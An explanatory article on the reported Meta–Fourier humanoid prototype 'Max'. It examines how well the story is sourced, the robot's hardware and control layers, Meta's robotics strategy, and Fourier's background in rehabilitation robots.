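# Meta's "Max" humanoid robot prototype, built with the Chinese company Fourier

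## What was reported about Max, and how firmly is it established?

Max is a humanoid robot prototype that Meta, the American company behind Facebook and Instagram, reportedly built with Fourier, a robotics company in Shanghai. The Information broke the news on Saturday, October 31, 2026, in *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, citing "people familiar with the initiative". Many shorter accounts followed. According to one of them, TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026), the robot is about five feet tall, the two companies built it in three months, and a second version is under way. People inside Meta reportedly call the prototype "Max", and the second version is called Max 2.

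A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two legs, two arms and a head. A prototype is an early working model that engineers build to find out what works, and it may never become a product for sale. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions. Meta offers consumers an agent called Muse, which runs on a family of AI models with the same name, and the reported idea is to give this agent a body.

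### One report and its retellings

The Information keeps most of its article behind a paywall, so most people know the details from other outlets, which added little reporting of their own.

Reuters relayed the story the same day. The version carried in AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026) has one sentence on the prototype, the partner and the second version, and another stating that Reuters "could not immediately verify the report". News agencies use this wording when they have not independently confirmed a story by the time they publish. Reuters was therefore not a second source, though the wording does not mean that it doubted the story.

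Within three days, sites in English, Chinese, German, Hungarian, Turkish, Hebrew and Spanish had the story, but this coverage does not amount to confirmation. Most of these sites credit The Information. However, 钛媒体's *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身*, a Chinese news brief of November 1, attributes the story to coverage citing insiders and names no outlet. Someone who read both that brief and an English article could reasonably take them for independent reports.

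The phrase "people familiar with the initiative" reveals little about the sources except that there was more than one. They could work at Meta, at Fourier or at a supplier, and they may not have seen the robot themselves. Meta showed Max to some of its employees at an internal robotics summit in late August, according to 凤凰网's *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人* (2026), which the Chinese portal republished from the technology site Kuai Keji. If so, a leak is easy to believe, because many people outside the project team had two months in which to talk. But the summit is itself one of the anonymous claims, so it gives the others little support.

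### What Meta and Fourier said

According to 凤凰网, which has the fullest account of Meta's response, a Meta spokesperson told The Information that the company faces the same reality as the rest of the industry when it needs parts that are hard to get in the United States. Meta also stressed that its work with Fourier is mainly internal research and experimentation, and that it currently has no plans to sell the prototypes.

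In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026) took Meta's reply as confirmation, at least of the collaboration. This seems right, because Meta could hardly explain the purpose of its work with Fourier, or rule out selling the prototypes, if neither existed. But the reply, as 凤凰网 relays it, doesn't cover the name Max, the three months, the robot's size and parts, or Max 2.

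Meta gave this reply to The Information, so its on-the-record statement reached the public through the same article as the anonymous claims. PCWPlus lists only that article and Reuters as its sources, and the version of the Reuters brief that AsiaOne published has no comment from Meta. This is probably a minor concern, because a company can quickly object if its spokesperson is misquoted, whereas outsiders can't check what an unnamed person told a reporter.

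Meta's statement that it has no plan to sell the robot applies only to its current machines, so it is compatible with Meta later selling a robot for people's homes. 钛媒体 reports, citing unnamed people, that the project's final goal is a finished consumer product, with no launch date set. TechNode likewise describes the current units as research machines that support the development of a future consumer robot. *Meta İnsansı Robotunu Çinli Fourier ile Yapmış* (2026), from the Turkish site Tamindir, summarizes Meta's position as having no plan to sell the prototype, which is accurate if read as referring only to the prototype.

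Fourier disclosed less, telling the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on Monday, November 2, that it would share any further updates through official channels. Liu and Tao (2026) reported this reply in *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* and added that Fourier had not formally confirmed the collaboration. The Chinese expert they interviewed made their comments about the partnership conditional on the report being accurate. Also on November 2, Fourier's founder and chief executive, Gu Jie, told Chinese media that it was not convenient to respond for now, according to 凤凰网.

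Fourier did not deny the story in either answer. A company under a confidentiality agreement with a large customer would talk like this, but so might a company that enjoyed the attention. Fourier's answers are still slight evidence for the story, because it could easily have denied it if it had no dealings with Meta. Meta's reply is much stronger evidence.

### What was already public

The evidence for Meta's interest in humanoid robots goes beyond anonymous sources. In May 2026 the company bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for robots. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a major initiative to build humanoid technology, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the deal had closed. The startup's staff were to work closely with Meta Robotics Studio, the company's robot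 hardware group.

Meta was already interested in humanoid robots in 2025. EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026) mentions an internal Meta memo from that year, which Reuters had reported on, about a new group in Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, for research on consumer humanoid robots.

Liu and Tao also point to a September job posting for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai and an October one for a product design engineer at the Robotics Studio in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen job covers work from early design to mass production. These postings are probably the best evidence from outside the report that Meta was doing robot hardware work in China that autumn. But no partner is named in either, and a company can hire engineers in Shanghai and Shenzhen for many reasons, so the link to Fourier still depends on the report and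 Meta's reply to it.

### What only the unnamed sources support

The remaining claims include most of the details people remember about Max, such as its height and weight, Nvidia computer, expressive face and five-fingered hands. They also include the claim, which 凤凰网 and Liu and Tao all repeat, that Li-Chen Miller, the Meta vice president in charge of robotics products, worked from Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months. The September start on Max 2 and the planned changes to its body, hands and sensors have the same origin.

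The fuller retellings agree closely on all this. For example, 凤凰网, PCWPlus, 钛媒体 and Tamindir all give a weight of about 48 kilograms. But they were working from the same original, so their agreement suggests that they copied it carefully and is not evidence that anyone weighed the robot.

Some of these claims are also easier to get wrong than others. Anyone who saw Max at the summit could describe its face and approximate height, but the three-month figure depends on when the work is taken to have started. 凤凰网 reports that the two companies drew on the hardware and experience from Fourier's three earlier generations of humanoids, and adapted the proportions, head, screen and cameras. A reader who sees only the figure could easily think they developed a humanoid from nothing in three months, which would be much more surprising than adapting an existing machine that quickly.

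EconoTimes wrote on October 31 that the report gave no details of the prototype's design, capabilities, schedule or intended use. That can't be true of The Information's original article, which opens by referring to efforts to develop robots for people's homes. EconoTimes was most likely working only from the Reuters brief, which does omit all of those details. EconoTimes also said the report did not describe Max as based on the GR-3, Fourier's latest full-size model. That remark probably describes only the brief too, so it is poor evidence about whether Max is based on the GR-3.

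### How the story changed in the retelling

The most important change in the reporting concerns housework. *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores* (Chen, 2026) presents chores as something Max can already do. TechNode describes the project as part of Meta's efforts to develop robots capable of household tasks, which makes chores the aim of the whole program and the prototype one step toward it. TechNode reports that Max can pick up small objects, and 凤凰网 gives small bottles and toys as examples.

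This mistake is easy to make because "Meta built a prototype as part of an effort to make robots that can do chores" is a clumsy headline, and cutting out the middle changes the meaning from a future robot that can do chores to a present one. Adding "reportedly" doesn't fix this, because it only signals that the report may be wrong, and the problem is that the headline overstates the report. The difference matters a good deal, since picking up a toy is a very small part of tidying a room.

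A day later, by contrast, Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, told readers not to expect the robot in homes anytime soon. That is a sensible guess about a research machine with no reported launch date, but the lack of a date doesn't mean that a launch is far off.

钛媒体 attributes the description of humanoid robots as the "physical embodiment" of Muse to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Hintze, in *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine*, also names Bosworth but reports the weaker claim that humanoids are a *possible* embodiment of the agent. PCWPlus reports a similar idea without naming a speaker, under a headline about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so readers could easily attribute the words to him. That attribution is probably mistaken. The topic tags on The Information's page include Bosworth but not Zuckerberg, which is thin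 evidence alone but fits the two accounts that name a speaker.

Even when attributed to the right executive, the remark is weaker evidence than an official statement of strategy. Bosworth reportedly made it inside the company, and the public has it second hand from anonymous sources, so it belongs with the other anonymous claims.

Other changes are smaller:

- Under the headline of the 凤凰网 article, Meta's official response is that buying parts in the United States is too hard. The spokesperson's reply, further down the same page, concerns only parts that are not readily available there and describes a problem the whole industry shares.
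- Diario del Pueblo's *Asociación entre Meta y Fourier destaca la complementariedad en robótica* (2026) is a Spanish version of the Global Times article. The English headline refers to a "reported" tie-up, while the Spanish one treats the partnership as settled, although the text beneath it still opens by mentioning a report.
- Liu and Tao date the original report to Sunday instead of Saturday. Time zones probably explain this. EconoTimes published at 4:31 p.m. UTC on Saturday, which was already past midnight in Beijing.

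Pictures deserve more suspicion than any of these. The Israeli article *מטא בנתה רובוט דמוי אדם עם חברה סינית* (לנגרמן, 2026) uses an image whose file name identifies it as output from Gemini, Google's AI model. Hintze's article has a picture of a friendly robot with Meta and Muse logos, labeled "AI-generated". Liu and Tao's article has a photograph of a real robot, but it is a Fourier GR Nano on display at a Shanghai conference in July. None of the three is evidence of what Max looks like, and the first two could easily lose their labels when people copy them to other sites.

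The company statements described here all date from the first three days of the story. Later coverage shifted toward commentary. *Meta's Max brings the 'Rosie the Robot' dream closer* (Sandle, 2026), published on November 11, discusses how hard it is for a machine to understand a home well enough to avoid tripping over the laundry basket. Its summary refers to "Meta's new humanoid prototype" without the word "reported", which is reasonable for the prototype's existence, given Meta's reply. It is unclear whether Fourier has since said anything more through those official channels.

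## What is Max, and how was it built?

Max is about the size of a short, slim adult, at roughly 1.5 meters (just under five feet) tall and 48 kilograms (106 pounds). These figures, like most details about Max, come from The Information's unnamed sources. The two most detailed lists of Max's parts are in 凤凰網 and in BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), an unsigned article on a Japanese financial site. The Japanese article needs some care because it credits Zuckerberg with the idea of a body for Muse, which other accounts credit to Bosworth, but its measurements match those in other accounts.

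Max is larger than at least one other friendly humanoid, Sprout, from the startup Fauna Robotics. Sprout is 3.5 feet (about 1 meter) tall and has a padded foam exterior, according to The Star's *Not ready for robots in homes?* (2026). A five-year-old could talk to Sprout at eye level, but it would struggle to work on a kitchen counter, which is usually about 90 centimeters high. Max could probably reach most of the counter. However, Max weighs 48 kilograms and could injure a child or a pet if it fell on them, and no account mentions padding on it.

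### Face, hands and shoes

Liu and Tao describe Max's face as a screen, as does Hintze. TechNode says the face can mimic human expressions. A screen can do this with animations, which engineers can change without touching the hardware, and it is much simpler to build than rubber skin moved by motors. Max also has two speakers in its chest.

Fourier already had experience with expressive robots. A company spokesperson told Semafor in *Humanizing the machines* that the two eyes of its "care-bot" convey feelings such as curiosity and hesitation. The care-bot is also softer to the touch than some other humanoids. It is probably the GR-3, which Fourier introduced in August 2025 for companionship and care. So Meta could have asked for an expressive face, but Fourier could just as well have suggested it.

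Max's hands have five fingers each and can pick up small bottles and toys. Sprout has grippers, which are simpler. Five fingers should let a robot use things designed for human hands, such as scissors or a spray bottle, but every extra finger adds moving parts to control and repair. Bottles and toys are fairly easy to handle because most of them are light and keep their shape. Fragile, soft and slippery things are harder to handle, and no account describes Max folding a shirt or holding a wet glass.

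凤凰网 reports that the companies added a "shoe" structure to the existing Fourier hardware, but doesn't explain why. Shoes could improve the robot's grip, make its steps quieter or protect a wooden floor, all of which matter more in a home than in a laboratory.

### What the computer does

Max runs on Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots from the American chip company Nvidia. The module combines a processor for AI models with memory and is small enough to fit inside the robot. In a typical humanoid, the computer receives a stream of camera images and readings of each joint's position. An AI model combines these with an instruction, such as "pick up the bottle", and computes the next short stretch of movement. Control software then turns that movement into commands for the motors, and the cycle repeats with new images.

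A two-legged robot could fall if it had to send its images to a data center and wait for the answer, because it balances like a weight on top of a stick. If nothing corrects a small lean, the lean soon starts growing by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*h*/*g*) seconds, where *h* is the height of the weight and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. If Max's center of mass is 0.8 meters above the floor, which is a guess from its height, this time is about 0.29 seconds. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up about a third of that time, and a dropped Wi-Fi connection could make the robot fall.

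Balance and movement therefore have to run on board, but slower jobs can run elsewhere. For example, someone who asks for a bottle can wait a second while a larger model in a data center interprets the request. Meta might run Muse remotely and control movement with Jetson Thor, but no account describes how Max divides the work.

The on-board computer draws on the same battery as the legs and arms, and it heats the inside of the body. More computing means either more frequent charging or a bigger, heavier battery for the legs to carry.

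Max's use of Jetson Thor is weak evidence of how capable it is, because other robot makers can buy the same module. BigGo ファイナンス suggests that Max strengthens Nvidia's position as a common supplier for humanoids, which seems right. The software and training data matter more than the computer, but the accounts contain almost nothing about either.

Only 钛媒体 mentions a separate software platform for motion control, so this is one of the least certain details about Max. The brief doesn't explain what the platform is separate from or which company wrote it. Such a platform would most likely handle the fast work of balancing and moving the joints, while AI models select the robot's actions. If so, Meta could in principle move its AI models to a different body later, with new control software.

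### Is Max an adapted Fourier robot?

In a broad sense, Max almost certainly builds on three earlier generations of Fourier humanoids, presumably the GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3. Without that head start, developing Max in three months would be remarkably fast. Fauna Robotics spent two years developing Sprout, according to The Star.

It is harder to tell how much of the new design came from Meta. In *傅利叶与Meta合作实为ODM样机模式*, Zhang Yuqi (2026) disputes that the two companies developed Max together. Several people in the industry told Zhang that Fourier was the original design manufacturer, meaning it designed and made the robot for a customer. They said Fourier had the same arrangement with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. They also said that only a few sample robots were involved, and that Fourier had put in its own money to win famous customers.

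Zhang's article is one of the few with new reporting, and it adds some support to the claim that the robots exist. However, Zhang's sources in the Chinese robotics industry are as anonymous as The Information's. They may partly have been reacting to news they had read, and they could include Fourier's competitors.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because a customer can send its own staff to a contract manufacturer and ask for many changes, and both companies could honestly call the result a collaboration. Meta's Li-Chen Miller reportedly worked directly on the prototype during those two months at the factory, which suggests that Meta did more than place an order and wait for delivery. Work has also started on a second version of the robot, which fits poorly with the claim by Zhang's sources that this is not a long-term project. But their account explains well how Meta, which had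 little experience building humanoids, had one so soon. Most likely, Fourier did the bulk of the mechanical engineering and Meta decided what the robot should be like.

It is also unclear which Fourier model Max most resembles. Max is probably not just a GR-3 with a new logo, because its proportions are different, but the companies could have kept the GR-3's joints and motors. They could also have borrowed from the GR Nano or the N1, a humanoid Fourier open-sourced in April 2025.

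No clear photograph or parts list of Max has appeared in the coverage. A photograph would help show whether Max shares a design with one of Fourier's robots, because the number and position of the joints are hard to disguise. A parts list would be better, since matching motors and gearboxes would show a shared design even under a different shell. A match with the N1 would be the easiest to check, because outsiders can compare Max with whatever design files Fourier has published.

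### When the work happened

No account gives a start date. If the robot took three months to build and was ready for the internal summit in late August, work began by about the end of May. BigGo ファイナンス also puts the start about three months before the showing, but this appears to come from the same calculation.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Around late May | Work on Max begins | Inferred from the three-month build and the August showing |
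| Probably between June and August | Miller spends almost two months at Fourier's factory | The stay is reported, but its dates are inferred |
| Late August | Meta shows Max at an internal robotics summit | Reported, from unnamed people |
| September | Work on Max 2 begins | Reported, from unnamed people |

Work on Max could have started earlier if the robot was ready some time before the summit, or if "three months" leaves out the planning. It could have started later if Meta showed an unfinished machine. A late May start would fit with Meta's purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence that month, but nothing in the reports connects the two.

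Miller, a vice president, was in Shanghai for up to two thirds of the build if the stay fell within it, which suggests that the project was more than a minor experiment. The US import ban of July 2026 did not stop the companies from starting another prototype, Max 2, which followed within weeks of the summit.

### What the plans for Max 2 suggest about Max

Several accounts list the same four planned changes: a redesigned torso, better hands, a projector and extra sensors for stairs. BigGo ファイナンス also mentions other, routine improvements. The list is the best available clue to Max's weaknesses, but a planned change doesn't prove that the old part failed, since engineers sometimes change a part only to try an alternative.

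钛媒体 reports that the sensors are meant to let the robot go up and down stairs, which suggests that Max can't do this, or can't do it reliably. To climb stairs, a robot has to know where the edge of each step is to within a few centimeters, and its body or the object it is carrying can block the view from its head. Extra cameras lower down, or sensors in the feet, would help.

The new hands are supposed to be more precise and will have a different mechanical structure, so at least part of the problem seems to be in the hardware, which better AI alone would not fix. The modest examples of what Max can hold fit this explanation. A hand that can close around a toy may still be unable to turn a key, which requires accurate fingertips and some sense of how hard they are pressing.

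The projector is for showing visual content, according to 钛媒体. Max already has a screen, but it serves as the robot's face, so a recipe or a video call would have to replace the face or share a small space with it. The projector could show them on a wall instead. Since it doesn't help Max walk or lift, adding it suggests that Meta wants people to talk to and watch the robot as well as use it for physical work.

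The torso is the hardest to interpret. In many humanoids it holds the battery and computer, and it affects balance and the arms' reach. A redesign could make room for the projector, improve cooling or let the robot bend lower to pick things up from the floor. Or the first torso may have been close to an existing Fourier design, which Meta now wants to replace. BigGo ファイナンス lists Max's torso as a "standard design", but the phrase appears in no other account and may have been added only to fill a space in the site's comparison table.

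### What remains unreported

Most of the figures that a buyer or a rival engineer would ask for are missing:

- **Joints.** The number of joints, and how far each one turns, would show whether Max can crouch, twist at the waist or reach a high shelf.
- **Battery life.** It is unknown how long Max runs on a charge, or whether it can charge itself.
- **Payload.** Small bottles and toys put only a very low minimum on what it can lift. A full laundry basket weighs several kilograms and takes two hands.
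- **Speed.** None of the accounts describes how fast Max walks, or even whether it walked at the summit.
- **Cost.** Neither company has given a price or a budget. If Fourier did cover part of the expense, as Zhang's sources claim, then what Meta paid would understate what the robot cost to build.
- **Safety.** There is nothing about what Max does when it loses its balance or bumps into someone.

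The biggest gap in the reports is how much Max does without a human operator. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. Companies use it to collect training data, but it can also make a robot look much more capable than it is. It is unclear from the reports whether a person was guiding Max's fingers when it picked up a toy. If so, the hands work, but the AI may have done very little. Finding and grasping the toy by itself, in a room it had not seen before, would be a much more important result.

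## Why does Meta want a humanoid robot?

Meta wants its AI to run the robots people will have at home. In 2025 Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said other companies could make those robots, much as many companies make phones that run Google's Android. Max doesn't quite fit this plan, because a company that only wants to license software doesn't obviously need its own robot, especially one with a face and shoes.

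### From the laboratory to a robotics group

Meta studied robots for years before it planned to sell any robotics products. Its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory works on how machines perceive and act in their surroundings. In 2019 the laboratory released Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to navigate scanned homes, and in 2024 it presented Digit 360, a fingertip sensor that gives robot hands a sense of touch. In June 2025 Meta introduced a model to help train robots by predicting how the physical world will respond to their actions, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push*.

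Meta began work on a consumer humanoid in Reality Labs in early 2025. According to EconoTimes, Bosworth wrote in the internal memo about the new group that its work would aim at "maximizing Llama's platform capabilities". Llama was Meta's main family of AI models at the time, and GZERO Media's *Meta's next AI goal* reported that the robots would run on it. From the start, then, the robots were partly a new use for AI that Meta was already building.

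Early reports already described plans for both a Meta robot and software for other companies' robots. PYMNTS mentions both without ranking them. Mashdigi's *Meta's Reality Labs seems to be working with China's Unitree Robotics* puts the software first, with some robots created along the way. It lists folding clothes, serving water and loading dishwashers among the first intended tasks. It also reports that Meta held early talks with the robot makers Unitree, in China, and Figure AI, in California. If that is right, Meta was considering a Chinese partner more than a year before work on Max began.

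*Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* (Heath, 2025) reports that Bosworth set up the group at Zuckerberg's direction. Heath took the comparison to augmented reality (AR), the technology behind Meta's smart glasses, to mean that Meta would spend billions of dollars on robots. Marc Whitten, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, led the team. Meta also hired the roboticist Sangbae Kim from MIT, and Bosworth persuaded Jinsong Yu, who had designed the software for Meta's Orion glasses prototype, not to retire.

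Meta established its Robotics Studio in the same year to develop the underlying technology, according to Humanoid Guide's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence for humanoid push*. Miller, who later spent the two months at Fourier's factory, moved to robotics after Meta launched its latest AR devices. Digital Watch's *Meta pushes deeper into robotics with key hardware move* reports that the same organization handles Meta's robots and its AR and virtual reality products. That makes some sense, since glasses and headsets also combine cameras, batteries and small computers in something people have at home. Meta may also be interested in robots because Reality Labs keeps making heavy losses. Digital Watch cites analysts who see robots as a way to diversify it.

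### What Meta bought in May 2026

Assured Robot Intelligence was about a year old and had about 20 people when Meta bought it. *Meta buys a humanoid brain* (Mossalgue, 2026) describes it as a San Diego startup that built foundation models for humanoids doing household tasks. A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on many robot tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

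Lerrel Pinto, a professor at New York University, and Xiaolong Wang, a former Nvidia researcher, founded Assured Robot Intelligence. Pinto had earlier co-founded Fauna Robotics, the maker of the small humanoid Sprout. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026. Less is known about Assured Robot Intelligence's AI software. The startup's website was a single page that didn't describe it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026), so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the founders and Meta have said.

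Not all of those descriptions suggest home use. According to Humanoid Guide, the startup's stated aim was to help robots operate in "high value labor markets", which sounds more like paid work in factories or warehouses than housework. The same model could in principle serve both, but the focus on homes may have come more from Meta than from the startup. According to Wang's post about the deal, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*, work for customers had convinced the team that it needed one general-purpose physical agent, ideally with a humanoid body.

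Meta emphasized the team's expertise in robot control, self-learning and "whole-body humanoid control", according to ICTbusiness' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence*. Whole-body control means coordinating the legs, torso and arms. When a robot reaches for a cup, its center of mass moves, so it has to lean or shift its feet to avoid falling over.

PYMNTS also quotes Wang as writing that scaling would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". With teleoperation, each hour of robot data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. People already do chores all day, so recordings of them could supply far more examples. But a video of someone washing a glass doesn't record how hard they squeeze it, and a robot's hand isn't shaped like theirs. Wang wrote that Meta's "ecosystem" had the key components for this approach. Smart glasses with cameras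 are an obvious candidate, though that is a guess.

The team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's AI models, rather than the hardware division where the humanoid effort had started. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) reports that the team was to work with the Robotics Studio on "in-house humanoid hardware and AI". So Meta was apparently still developing its own hardware in May, when work with Fourier probably began.

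Meta's robotics budget is not public, and neither is the price it paid for the startup. Coverage of the purchase often mentioned that Meta had just raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $125 billion and $145 billion. But Meta attributed that increase to component costs and data centers, according to THE Journal's *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (2026).

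### Bosworth's case for software

Bosworth explained the strategy to Heath in September 2025. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Robots can already stand, run and do flips, because the ground is very stable.
2. Handling objects with fingers, known as dexterous manipulation, is much harder. Bosworth picked up Heath's glass of water and said that a robot would probably crush it or spill the water.
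3. The bottleneck is therefore software. Hardware is hard too, but it isn't what holds robots back.
4. The data to train that software doesn't exist yet, so Meta has to create it. Its new AI lab can then build the models.
5. Meta should license the resulting software to any company whose robot meets its specifications. "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers," Bosworth said.

To lift the glass of water, the robot has to grip it hard enough to hold it without crushing it. If two fingers press on opposite sides of a glass of mass *m*, each must press with a force of at least *mg*/(2*μ*) to hold it up, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the glass. For a full glass of 0.4 kilograms and a *μ* of 0.5, that is about 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, it is about 10 newtons, which might be enough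 to crumple a thin plastic cup. It is hard to judge from camera images how slippery a glass is. People rely on touch, tightening their grip without thinking when they feel the glass start to slip.

This is what Bosworth meant when he said that the "sensor loop" doesn't exist for a robot to fetch keys from a jeans pocket. The robot can't see its fingers inside the pocket, so it would have to repeatedly move them, feel what happened and adjust. Meta planned to build a world model, an AI model that predicts what a given movement by the robot will do. Software could then test many finger movements in the model, reject those that would spill water, and send the best one to the real hand.

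Bosworth is probably right that software holds back manipulation more than it holds back walking, but the hardware may still not be good enough. Software can't completely make up for fingertips that lack the sensors to detect a glass slipping. Bosworth told Heath that a robot hand doesn't need 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and that two thumbs would do. A year later Max had five-fingered hands, perhaps only because Fourier had them available. The redesign planned for Max 2 suggests that the hardware has been more of a problem than Bosworth expected.

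Data is another weak point. Bosworth said he couldn't see how Tesla, which collects driving data from the cars it has sold, would get comparable data for its humanoid, Optimus. Meta has the same problem, since it had no robots in people's homes either, and a company that only licenses software depends on its customers to sell enough of them. Buying a startup that wanted to learn from recordings of people looks like a partial solution.

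A commenter on Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Are Meta's Next 'AR-Sized Bet'* raised a problem with the licensing plan. Companies design a robot's hardware and software together, the commenter argued, so nobody would build a dexterous hand first and look for software afterwards. Licensing was easier for phones because an app works much the same whichever company made the touchscreen. A model trained on one hand may work badly on another with different fingers, motors or sensors. Bosworth's condition that robots meet Meta's specifications would help, but a specification strict enough to solve the problem would leave manufacturers little freedom in designing the hand. They might then prefer to train their own models.

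### Is Max a test machine or a future product?

Building a robot with Fourier can fit Bosworth's plan well. Meta needs a body to test its software on, and it needs to know what a robot requires before it can write sensible specifications for other companies. Leaving much of the mechanical work to Fourier also makes sense for a company that doesn't want to be a hardware manufacturer. Meta's description of the project as mainly internal research supports this reading, as does the claim by Zhang's industry sources that Fourier made only a few samples.

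Bosworth also told Heath that Nvidia, Qualcomm and others were competing to supply the computing "backbone" for humanoids, and that Meta was considering its options. Max's Nvidia computer let Meta start without designing a chip. That suits a test machine, but it would also suit a product, so the choice of computer is weak evidence for either.

The robot's design is better evidence that Meta wants a product. To study how a robot should hold a glass, Meta could bolt two arms to a table, which would be cheaper and couldn't fall over. The expressive face and planned projector make more sense if Meta wants to learn what kind of robot people would like to live with. Even if Meta is testing a complete software platform, including how robots talk to people, that platform is already designed around a particular kind of home robot.

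The reported goal of a consumer robot and the Shenzhen job posting that Liu and Tao found also suggest a product. But neither shows who would make the robot or whose name would be on it. Fourier or another company could sell it with Meta's software inside.

Meta could both license its software to robot makers and sell a robot of its own. Google did both with Android, which is Bosworth's own comparison. It licensed Android to phone makers, but it also had the Taiwanese company HTC build the Nexus One, which Google sold under its own brand in 2010. That phone showed other manufacturers what the software could do, and Max's successors could do the same for robot makers.

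Max is probably a test machine for a home robot that Meta wants to see built, though Meta may not have decided whether to sell that robot or leave that to other companies. The best new evidence that Meta is still pursuing its licensing plan would be a second robot maker using its software, or published specifications that any manufacturer could follow. The coverage so far mentions neither, and all of Bosworth's public remarks about licensing predate Max by months.

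### What it would mean to give Muse a body

Under the plan in the 2025 memo, the robots would make more use of Llama. By the time of Max, Meta reportedly planned to give its Muse agent a body, which 钛媒体 takes to mean letting the agent carry out real tasks in the home.

An agent without a body can act only through other software, so it might order dishwasher tablets but can't load the dishwasher. With a robot, the same agent could presumably do both, using information it already has about its owner. Someone on the way home could use their phone to ask for the table to be cleared, and the robot could take into account guests listed in the calendar the agent manages. This is an interpretation of Bosworth's short remark about "physical embodiment", and Meta hasn't explained publicly how Muse and the robot would share information.

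Max seems to have the sensors it needs for conversation. Its cameras and other sensors recognize gestures from up to 3 meters away and voices from up to 5 meters, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites The Information. Those ranges would cover most living rooms. But understanding a request is only a small part of carrying it out, and the rest needs different software.

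Many humanoids divide the work into three layers. Meta has not published speeds for Max, so the ones below are typical of such robots.

| Layer | What it receives | What it produces | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-based agent, such as Muse | A spoken request, images of the room, stored information about the household | A short instruction, such as "put the glass by the sink" | One step every few seconds, or slower |
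| Robot foundation model | The instruction, camera images, joint positions | The next short stretch of movement | A few to a few dozen times a second |
| Motion controller | The planned movement, readings from the joints and balance sensors | Commands to the motors | Hundreds of times a second or more |

Suppose someone asks such a robot to clear a table that has five dinner plates, a half-full glass of water and a child's drawing on it. The agent has to work out what "clear" means here. The plates should go to the kitchen, but the drawing probably shouldn't go in the bin, and the person may still want the water. The agent could ask about the glass while it starts on the plates. Today's language models are good at this kind of reasoning about words, objects and people.

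The agent then sends the foundation model an instruction to pick up the plates. The model finds them in the camera images and produces a movement for the arms and fingers, perhaps covering the next second. It has to detect a fork sticking out between two plates and change the movement if the stack starts to tilt, but it doesn't need the information that guests are coming.

The motion controller makes the body follow that movement without falling over. Five dinner plates weigh about 3 kilograms. If a 48-kilogram robot holds them half a meter in front of its center of mass, the combined center of mass moves forward by 3 × 0.5 / (48 + 3) meters, or about 3 centimeters, not counting the weight of the outstretched arms. The controller has to lean the robot back to compensate, and it can't wait for the agent to compute a response.

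Any of the layers can fail, and the fix depends on which one did. If the robot throws away the drawing, the agent misunderstood the request, and a better language model might help. If the robot understands the request but drops the glass, the fault lies in the foundation model, the controller or the hand. After the glass breaks, the agent should drop the original plan, warn people about the pieces and perhaps leave the sweeping to someone else.

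The boundaries between the layers aren't fixed. Some developers train one model to both interpret the request and produce the movements, so no information is lost between those steps. An instruction like "pick up the glass" doesn't convey that the glass is wet. But a model large enough to reason well may be too slow to guide a hand.

Meta is stronger in some of these layers than in others. It already has the agent. The team from Assured Robot Intelligence brought experience with foundation models and whole-body control, but Meta has not shown publicly what the team can do on Max. The controller may be partly Fourier's, since a company that builds a walking robot normally has to write one. Improvements in Muse would therefore make the robot better at understanding what people want, but would do little to help it hold things like the glass of water that Bosworth picked up in 2025.

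## Who is Fourier?

Fourier made rehabilitation equipment for hospitals before it made humanoids, and it still makes that equipment. It is older than most Chinese humanoid makers but much smaller than the leading ones, and accounted for about 2% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025.

Fourier's founder, Gu Jie (Alex Gu in English), has a degree in mechanics and first worked on signal processing and instrument testing at National Instruments, an American maker of test equipment, according to CompassList's *Alex Gu (Gu Jie)*. Gu turned to medicine after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which injured hundreds of thousands of people. Gu recalled in CompassList's *Fourier Intelligence* that few people in China knew about rehabilitation before the earthquake, and that many rehabilitation centers then suddenly opened across the country. Gu began developing rehabilitation robots in 2009 and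 started a first company in 2012. A maker of rehabilitation devices bought it in 2015, and Gu founded Fourier that July.

### Robots for patients relearning to move

After a stroke, a patient may have to repeat the same step or reach many hundreds of times to recover the movement. A therapist who supports the leg by hand gets tired, but an exoskeleton, a motorized frame worn around the limbs, can keep supporting it.

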